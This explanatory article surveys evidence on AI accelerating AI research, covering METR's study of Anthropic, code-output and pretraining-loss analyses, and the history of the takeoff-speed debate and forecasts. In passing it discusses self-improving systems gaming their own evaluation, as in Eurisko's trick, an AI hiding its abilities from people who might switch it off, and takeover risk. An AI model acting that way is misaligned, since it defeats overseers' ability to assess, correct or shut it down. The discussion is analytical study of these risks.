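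*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) presents a system based on the Darwin Gödel Machine that evolves both programming agents and the AI reviewers that grade their work. A new reviewer replaces the old one only if it agrees better with a fixed set of reliable judgements, such as human decisions to accept or reject a piece of code. When a reviewer is replaced, the system discards the old reviewer's scores.

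They compared this search with one whose judge never changed. With the same amount of computing, the two searches did equally well at first. The search with the fixed judge then found no better agent, while the other kept improving. The table shows how many unseen programming tasks each agent solved with GPT-6 Astra, depending on how long the model reasoned.

| Reasoning effort | Ordinary scaffold | Evolved with a fixed judge | Evolved with improving judges |
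|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

Improving the judge therefore helped, but the benefit of the whole process shrank from 13.3 percentage points at low effort to 2.7 at high effort. A better scaffold partly makes up for a model that reasons too little, and helps less when the model reasons for longer. The evolved agents' scores are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests the test was small. If it had 28 tasks, the two evolved agents differed by two tasks at low effort.

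### Whether the limits will give way

Clune, who worked on POET, the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, expects researchers to overcome all these obstacles. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an interview for Der Spiegel (Schlak, 2026), he compares self-improving AI with image generation before 2016, which was poor but became startlingly good within a few years. He thinks solutions exist and only need refining. He puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He has a stake in the outcome, because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI.

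The comparison with images only partly supports his optimism. People can see at once whether a picture looks real, but it may take a long experiment to establish the value of a change to an AI system. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI, told Schlak that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". If an AI cannot judge whether its latest idea is good, he argues, the loop may stop after one round. He adds that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve.

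Clune and his colleagues also see evaluation as unfinished. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests evolving the tasks along with the agents, and *Hyperagents* accepts that a fully self-modifying system should be able to change how it evaluates itself. A system free to do so would risk repeating Eurisko's trick on a larger scale. Iacob and colleagues guard against this by checking each new judge against outside evidence, though their method still needs some trusted judgements to start from. Their Cambridge MLSys blog post, *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), argues that every self-improving system should upgrade its evaluation automatically. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says self-improvement may fizzle out because good evaluation cannot grow fast enough.

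The fixed model may be the easiest limit to remove, since AI companies train new models all the time. Clune and his colleagues left retraining out of the Darwin Gödel Machine because it takes so much computing power. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) applies self-improvement to the research process, so that the system would also become more efficient at finding improvements. But AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents' poor performance at such research as an unresolved bottleneck.

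Schmidhuber sees the speed of light and the available computing power as the remaining limits. He expects the real leap to come once robots can operate the machines and tools that only people can operate today, and so can build more robots. The physical world would give such a system an almost inexhaustible supply of problems and a test that is hard to cheat, because a badly designed machine does not work. Testing ideas there is also slow and expensive, so Reed expects AI to take a long time to learn most skills.

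## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar experiments, AI systems rewrote their own scaffolds on modest budgets. AI companies run a much larger loop, in which current models write code and do some of the research for the next ones. Researchers have tried to estimate how much this speeds up AI research, using benchmark scores, the amount of code staff produce, surveys and pretraining loss.

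### METR's study of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

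The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

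Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described this as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower, covering well-specified tasks, most of which can be completed and have clear answers. Progress on less clearly defined work could have been slower.

The estimated speed-up also depends on the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of treating the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, and METR offered two possible reasons why this is lower than 1.9. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison misleading.

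The result depends heavily on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks these internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with the large model Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He says one could argue for that view from the public models alone. Adding the internal models raised an earlier company estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

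A mixture of the two explanations is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data quite well. The jump could reflect a larger model, in which case only the steeper slope would need another explanation, such as help from AI.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025.

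The blogger nostalgebraist suggested one such cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024. ECI scores for the industry's best models started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced models that reason at length. That change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up then, but they did by a similar amount in late 2025. METR may therefore have measured the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic about a year after OpenAI.

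Three of Epoch AI's four measures also showed an earlier acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training may not have focused on such conditions. A benchmark trend can therefore steepen because companies have started training for that kind of work, even if their researchers are no faster.

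METR and nostalgebraist could both be right about late 2025, but they disagree about what kept progress fast a year later. OpenAI's scores kept rising at the faster rate after 2024, although AI agents at that time were too weak to explain it. So Anthropic's continued fast progress is not, by itself, good evidence that AI was responsible.

METR had further evidence, but most of it is secret. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR could disclose the removals. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration, and the analysis behind its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR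 added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question.

### Anthropic's own estimate

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's published risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than 2x. A private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate slightly under 2x. Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower than that estimate, but considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97x.

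The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The threshold requires capabilities to improve, or the company to expect them to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

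Anthropic later told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, believes Anthropic has already met it. The measurement has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the company's true figure could be above or below two.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the increase in three steps:

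1. Capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If growth in training compute stays the same, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, she uses a range of two to three times.
2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If compute and labour matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling it then takes four to nine times as much labour.
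3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, she guesses, the increase must be about tenfold.

Cotra compares her estimated tenfold speed-up to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from giving each researcher nine colleagues, who would duplicate work and have to coordinate. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models. That is close to Cotra's estimate, but self-reports have been unreliable.

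Step 2 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1 in the earlier formula for compute and labour. If labour replaces compute less easily, the required increase is larger. At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of extra labour could more than double output. So if AI labour made algorithmic progress two to three times as fast, that would be evidence against the tightest compute bottlenecks, but this inference depends on METR's undisclosed evidence about the cause.

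### What more code implies for research

Code output gives a separate estimate of how much faster researchers are working. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as many lines a day to the company's shared code as before AI agents began writing much of it. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity, not quality. The company also said that it does not reward people for the number of lines they write.

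Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, nevertheless thinks the figure is informative. Kwa (2026) assumes that Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else they do. In the simplest economic model, research output then rises with the square root of code output, so eight times as much code would make a researcher about 2.8 times as productive.

The answer hardly depends on how easily code and other work can substitute for each other. If they are strong complements, researchers would move their time from coding to whatever was holding them back, so total code could rise eightfold only if AI had made coding extremely fast. If code can easily replace other work, researchers would spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up would produce the same amount of code. These effects nearly cancel when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which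 happens to be close to eight.

They do not cancel at every level. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reports, citing a securities filing, that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The last column of the table applies Kwa's formula to a 45-fold increase.

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Researcher productivity with 8 times the code | Researcher productivity with 45 times the code |
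|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times | 6.7 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times | 12.2 times |

The newer figure is therefore much less informative than it looks. Using it requires knowing how Anthropic's researchers now divide their time. The lowest estimate in that column is hard to believe, because it implies that AI has made coding about 550 times as fast.

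Kwa lists several reasons why even the eightfold figure could mislead:

- *Routine code.* AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than the code that matters most. Allowing for this lowers his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- *Longer code.* In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for each task, though the interval ran from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 lowers the estimate further, to between 1.8 and 2.1.
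- *Code of little use.* People now build things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page that displays how a project's tasks depend on one another.
- *Enjoyment.* Researchers may code more than their work requires because AI has made it fun.

His own central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. He left out any help AI gives with tasks other than coding. If AI made those tasks 1.3 times as fast, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

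When researchers become more productive, the company as a whole speeds up by less. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour 55% of the weight and compute 45%. On that formula, if compute stays the same, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and researchers must be 3.5 times as productive to double its speed. This could explain why Anthropic reported in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling its overall pace, even though its researchers were producing several times as much code.

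### Anthropic's figures on its own research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might have misjudged how much a person contributed.

Even if the figure is right, the direct speedup could still be small. If Claude did 26% of the work entirely by itself and people did the rest as before, they would finish 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold increase in research labour would require AI to help greatly with the other 74% too, or to do research that people would never have had time for. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and automate nearly all of it by the end of that year.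 The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the first 26%.

Anthropic has also published results from internal tests. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

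The second test is closer to an open-ended task, because a faster program is always better, although there is a limit to how fast each program can get. It is scored automatically, so it suits today's training methods well. A 52-fold gain on the test doesn't make real training runs 52 times as fast, because companies have already optimised their main training code. Speeding up that code also doesn't make designing experiments any faster.

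### Why surveys are weak evidence

In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much more valuable their work was because of AI. They estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group in the survey, probably because they knew about earlier research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their work.

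Kwa describes a 2025 METR trial in which experienced developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them about 20% slower. The developers had little practice with the tools, unlike Anthropic's staff now, and the tools have since become far better. The trial still shows how much developers' impressions of their speed can differ from measurements. It has become difficult to repeat because developers now dislike working without AI.

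Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate of 4 in March 2026. In a smaller survey, 4 of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold. METR (2026) found such answers useful but hard to convert into a speed. It had earlier criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. In that review, METR also pointed out that an overall argument based on full automation could miss a substantial acceleration before AI could completely replace researchers.

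### Pretraining loss since early 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. OpenAI calculated it for every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the probability a model typically gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

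Lower loss is evidence of better pretraining, but it does not identify the cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes an explanation with no role for AI researchers:

1. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years.
2. During that time, its researchers kept finding improvements that it could not yet use in a large model.
3. A model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, brought them together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once.
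4. By then the company also had much more computing power than its earlier models had used, so it could train several larger models in quick succession.

The dates fit this account. The trend breaks at about the time of Spud, and gw estimates that the next big advance came five or six months later. That is enough time for a large training run, which outsiders usually estimate at three or four months. Two years of progress at the old rate would have lowered the loss by only 0.044, but on this account the old rate was unusually slow because of the delays.

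gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, only that it is the explanation others have to beat. It makes a prediction that could distinguish it from lasting help by AI. A backlog of ideas and unused chips runs out, so the fall in loss should slow down after a few models. If AI keeps finding better training methods, the fall should continue or get faster. With only a few models since the break, OpenAI's data cannot yet separate the two.

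On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response. Loss falls over time in both companies' charts. OpenAI measured its models on private code, so comparing the levels of the two curves would not show which company has the better model. Pachocki had proposed using loss to decide when companies should pause. Each company would stop at an agreed limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Kaplan finds loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in using it to decide when to pause.

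### Why loss and benchmarks disagree

By one measure, OpenAI's models improved seven times as fast, but broad measures of capability have not accelerated sharply. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, reports on a METR research note of 5 December about this mismatch. Loss breaks from its earlier trend, while ECI and another capability index, MCI, do not.

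The note suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures a single prediction at a time. In most benchmarks, a model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, so its score also depends on how much that reasoning helps. A new model might have a much lower loss than an old one but gain less from long reasoning, so its benchmark scores could stay on the old trend.

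METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its main reports. If the hypothesis is right, the sevenfold figure greatly exaggerates how much faster models are becoming useful, at least until later training teaches them to reason as effectively as their predecessors. The loss data are also hard to compare with METR's study of Anthropic, because the two measure different events. That study, relying mainly on benchmarks, found a change in the autumn of 2025, while the loss data show one in early 2026 at a different company.

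### Work that no program can grade

Most of these measures use tasks whose answers a computer can check, but no such check exists for choosing what to research next. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update on public models, included some work of this kind. It added tasks that would take people far longer than those in METR's original set, and tasks that are more open-ended.

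Capabilities were still improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers, as in METR's earlier measurements of time horizons. These tasks can be finished, even those that would take a person days or weeks.

Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

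Designing a test of AI is close to the work that AI companies need to automate. A good test has to measure something important, resist shortcuts and produce results that researchers can interpret, and its design can always be improved. The result is limited by its reliance on the opinions of a few specialists, who may have high standards because designing such tests is their job.

Models are also improving at designing evaluations. METR rated recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. An automatic test can grade thousands of answers, but an expert has to take the time to grade each evaluation design, and two experts may disagree about it.

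OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on real tasks its employees gave them than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set. AI as Normal Technology found that agents performed poorly at open-ended AI research. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by METR's results and welcomed the move to more creative tests.

If choosing experiments is the main bottleneck in AI research, large gains on checkable tasks will speed up research much less than you would expect from benchmark scores.

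### From a faster pace to a self-sustaining loop

METR's study is good evidence that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up, and moderate evidence that AI now causes much of the increase. A self-sustaining loop would also require each round of improvement to speed up the next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the study as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

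The main benchmark estimate compares two rates of progress and shows a single increase in speed. That increase could come from a one-off gain, such as a better training method or a new tool for programmers. A self-sustaining loop would make the rate keep rising.

A steady rate of progress would still be informative if AI were the cause, because Cotra reasons that AI would have to contribute more and more to maintain it. If AI's contribution grew faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, progress would accelerate again. A simple extrapolation on that assumption leads to superintelligence within a year, but the public data cover too short a period to test the assumption.

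The stock of chips has also been growing. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year, which on Greenblatt's weights raises the research input about 1.6-fold a year before any help from AI. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's speed-up, but ordinary growth may still be helping to sustain it. The evidence for a software intelligence explosion would be stronger if the rate of progress clearly rose a second time, across several companies, while their compute was growing more slowly than before.

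## Sudden or gradual: how the dispute has developed since 2008

People argued about the speed of takeoff long before anyone could measure how much AI contributes to AI research. The best-known early debate was in 2008, between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, in front of thousands of blog readers. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that debate and a later one between Yudkowsky and Christiano, who by then was the main defender of a gradual takeoff.

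### One threshold or many inventions

Hanson expected AI to change the world the way farming and industry did. In both cases, many people made separate inventions over decades or centuries, and each one made others possible. Gears led to the steam engine, and the steam engine led to the railway. Nobody can name the moment when industrialisation happened. If AI develops like this, no single program matters much, because improvements spread through the whole economy.

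Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built a roughly human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own work would quickly make it superintelligent. This might take a few hours or a few years, depending on when you start counting, and the first project to get there could leave everyone else behind. The two men therefore disagreed both about speed and about whether advanced AI would be a distinct product that somebody builds at a particular time and place. They debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, according to a sponsor's note in Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*.

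Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is human evolution. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, and so did the step from chimpanzees to humans. The first step changed little, while the second led to language, mathematics and eventually spaceships. The same proportional increase in brain size can therefore have very different effects.

Evolution took about seven million years to go from chimpanzee level to human level, out of roughly 500 million since the Cambrian period. If AI research, which began in the mid-1950s, followed the same proportions, it would take about a year to make that step. But there is no reason the two histories should follow the same proportions, and Astral Codex Ten calls the comparison forced.

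Each side could always find another analogy to support its view. Yudkowsky cited nuclear bombs, the Wright brothers and Bitcoin, which all went from not working to working with no half-successful version in between. The gradualists cited ships, computers and chess programs, which improved steadily for decades. By 2013 Yudkowsky had concluded that the analogies contradicted one another too much to settle anything, and that people should think directly about how self-improvement would work.

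He gave the example of minds that run a million times as fast as ours, which would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds and cover the time from Socrates to Turing in about 21 hours. It would be strange to expect them to take a year and a half to double the number of transistors on a chip just because human engineers did. This is a good reason not to extend a trend past the point where such minds replace human researchers. But it doesn't show that the replacement will be sudden, and Christiano argued that it would not be.

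### Christiano's case for an earlier and smoother change

Christiano set out his argument in 2018. It has four steps:

1. Before anyone can build an AI that is very good at something, someone can usually build one that is fairly good at it.
2. A fairly good AI is already valuable, so companies build it and use it.
3. This is also true of AI research. AI that speeds up the research a little comes before AI that speeds it up a lot.
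4. Progress therefore accelerates in stages, and AI has already changed the world a great deal by the time superintelligence arrives.

His economic test for step 4 is whether world output doubles over a four-year period before it doubles within a single year. When he debated Yudkowsky, he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Christiano admitted that the chimpanzee example was awkward for him, but replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could improve those abilities enormously. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales jump from almost nothing to millions when it opens one. AI companies are unlikely to overlook such an easy gain, because they are trying to make their systems useful. Christiano's smooth curve therefore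 depends on many people competing to find improvements, and he expected jumps to be more common in neglected fields.

In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky disputed several of these steps. Against step 2, he argued that nearly identical designs can have very different effects. For example, he said, nobody had launched a currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions a year before Bitcoin. He also thought Christiano had missed the main lesson of human evolution, which is that a small change can produce something far more general. The brain that evolved for chipping flint and outwitting other people could also design nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky argued that AI researchers might come across a similar change.

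He disputed step 4, arguing that AI could pass through the intermediate stage without much effect on the economy. For example, regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the cars worked. An AI that expected people to switch it off could also hide its abilities until it no longer had to.

His objection to step 3 compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. Suppose a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons. If each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, on average less than one neutron is left after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, there are about 22 million. A tiny improvement in self-improving AI might likewise turn a loop that dies out into one that runs away. So "before" might mean a month or even an hour before, rather than five years.

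Astral Codex Ten doubted that AI has anything like the loss of neutrons. In the research equation, the growing difficulty of finding ideas has a similar effect. But a factor only slightly above or below 1 takes many generations to matter. A reactor goes through 10,000 generations quickly, whereas 10,000 passes round the self-improvement loop would take 2,500 years if each took three months. Crossing the threshold of 1 therefore brings a sudden change only if the passes are very short or the factor soon rises well above 1.

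Astral Codex Ten also argued that AI could do two-thirds of the work of AI research without being able to do all of it, just as interns in some laboratories do much of the work but still need a professor for the hardest problems. A sudden jump would require a long period in which better AI hardly helped with the research, followed by a point at which it could do everything.

### Why it was hard to find a bet

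The two men also disagreed about what a smooth trend proves. A commenter pointed out that the GPT models had mostly followed the existing trend in predicting a standard collection of text. Yudkowsky replied that such a trend is little use unless you know which point on it corresponds to which ability. He said you could extend it to predict roughly when a model would reach a certain score, but not when one could invent a superweapon. Christiano asked him to name a measure he did care about, such as revenue or the number of jobs AI does, and offered to make gradualist predictions about that. Much the same argument returned in 2026, when Pachocki linked pretraining loss to new abilities.

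It was hard to find a prediction that would separate the two views, because Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected steady growth, though Yudkowsky expected it to end in a sudden catastrophe.

Christiano later argued that steady growth should still count as evidence for slow takeoff. Suppose a believer in fast takeoff thinks AI's yearly revenue before takeoff could peak anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with every tenfold step equally likely. When revenue passes $1 billion, a third of that range is ruled out, and the odds shift towards slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion, they have shifted by a factor of three in total. A critic objected that fast takeoff implies nothing about the revenue of weaker systems, just as conservation of energy doesn't determine how quickly a radioactive element decays. Christiano answered that it does, because if weaker systems transform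 the economy first, takeoff is slow by definition.

The exchange moved some readers towards Yudkowsky. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Christiano's economic prediction a 69% chance, about four points lower than before. In a small survey, the median answer rose from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly for Christiano) to 9 (strongly for Yudkowsky).

### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a question on which they disagreed: whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance below 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as above 16%. Christiano thought bronze or silver was more likely, at perhaps 20%.

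Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's. In July 2025, general language models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the human contestants did, without tools or internet access. A prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

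Since Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, someone who had trusted both men equally and had no other evidence should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won, that person should have trusted Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky. Christiano had suggested this scoring, but added that it would be reasonable to change one's mind much less, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

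Christiano had also written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on a slow, smooth increase in scale. But it would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had worked on automated proof and there was almost no trend to extend.

Yudkowsky made the better forecast, but progress towards gold-medal standard looked quite gradual. DeepMind's specialised systems had reached silver-medal standard a year earlier, so a fairly good system came before a very good one, as Christiano's argument predicts.

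### From compute models to *AI 2027*

In 2023, Davidson's compute-based model projected that going from partial to full automation would take three years, with no sudden jump. This made it easier to see that gradual progress can be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it.

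Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, presented a detailed scenario leading to superhuman AI. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median. If the probabilities were, for example, 20% for 2027, 15% for 2028, and smaller amounts spread over many later years, 2027 would be the most likely year even though AGI would probably arrive after it.

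Progress at first seemed slower than in the scenario. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that by August 2025 models might be able to do tasks that take people eight hours, at 50% reliability, but they could not. METR's time horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. Progress was therefore around 50% faster than before, but there were no very large jumps.

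The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since publishing *AI 2027*. It uses two milestones. An *automated coder* is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* is, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human team in the world with no AI.

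| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters expect it in 2027 |

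In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change to faster progress on coding tasks. METR had also revised its time-horizon measure, and the new version showed a steeper trend. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly and felt more confident in them.

METR published its study of Anthropic less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the study to calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They put this five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, in which progress reaches that speed in the spring of 2027. They now see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

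They made several estimates of when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much each gain in benchmark scores speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
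| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The straight-line estimate assumes that automation will not speed progress up any further, and it still gives a date in 2027. The forecast therefore requires only that the recent pace continue, not that an intelligence explosion has already started. The last method includes further automation, which is partly why its date is earlier. When Lifland and colleagues also constrained the speed-up in May 2026 to only 1.2-fold, the model gave a later date.

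These estimates are less independent than they look in the table, because most of them start from what happened at one company over a few months. Even in the group's most aggressive model, a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November had less than a 4% chance. The model could be wrong, as its makers concluded, but METR's figure could also be too high. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.24-fold, and there would be much less reason to move the date.

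### Changes of mind in late 2026

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, Christiano gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that time closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if companies take no precautions that would slow them much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board, but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

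His forecast extends the present course of development and doesn't depend on a missing discovery, so it doesn't mean that he has adopted Yudkowsky's theory. He argues that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he fears, China could steal a superintelligence partway through an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer risk slowing down even if their models were going out of control.

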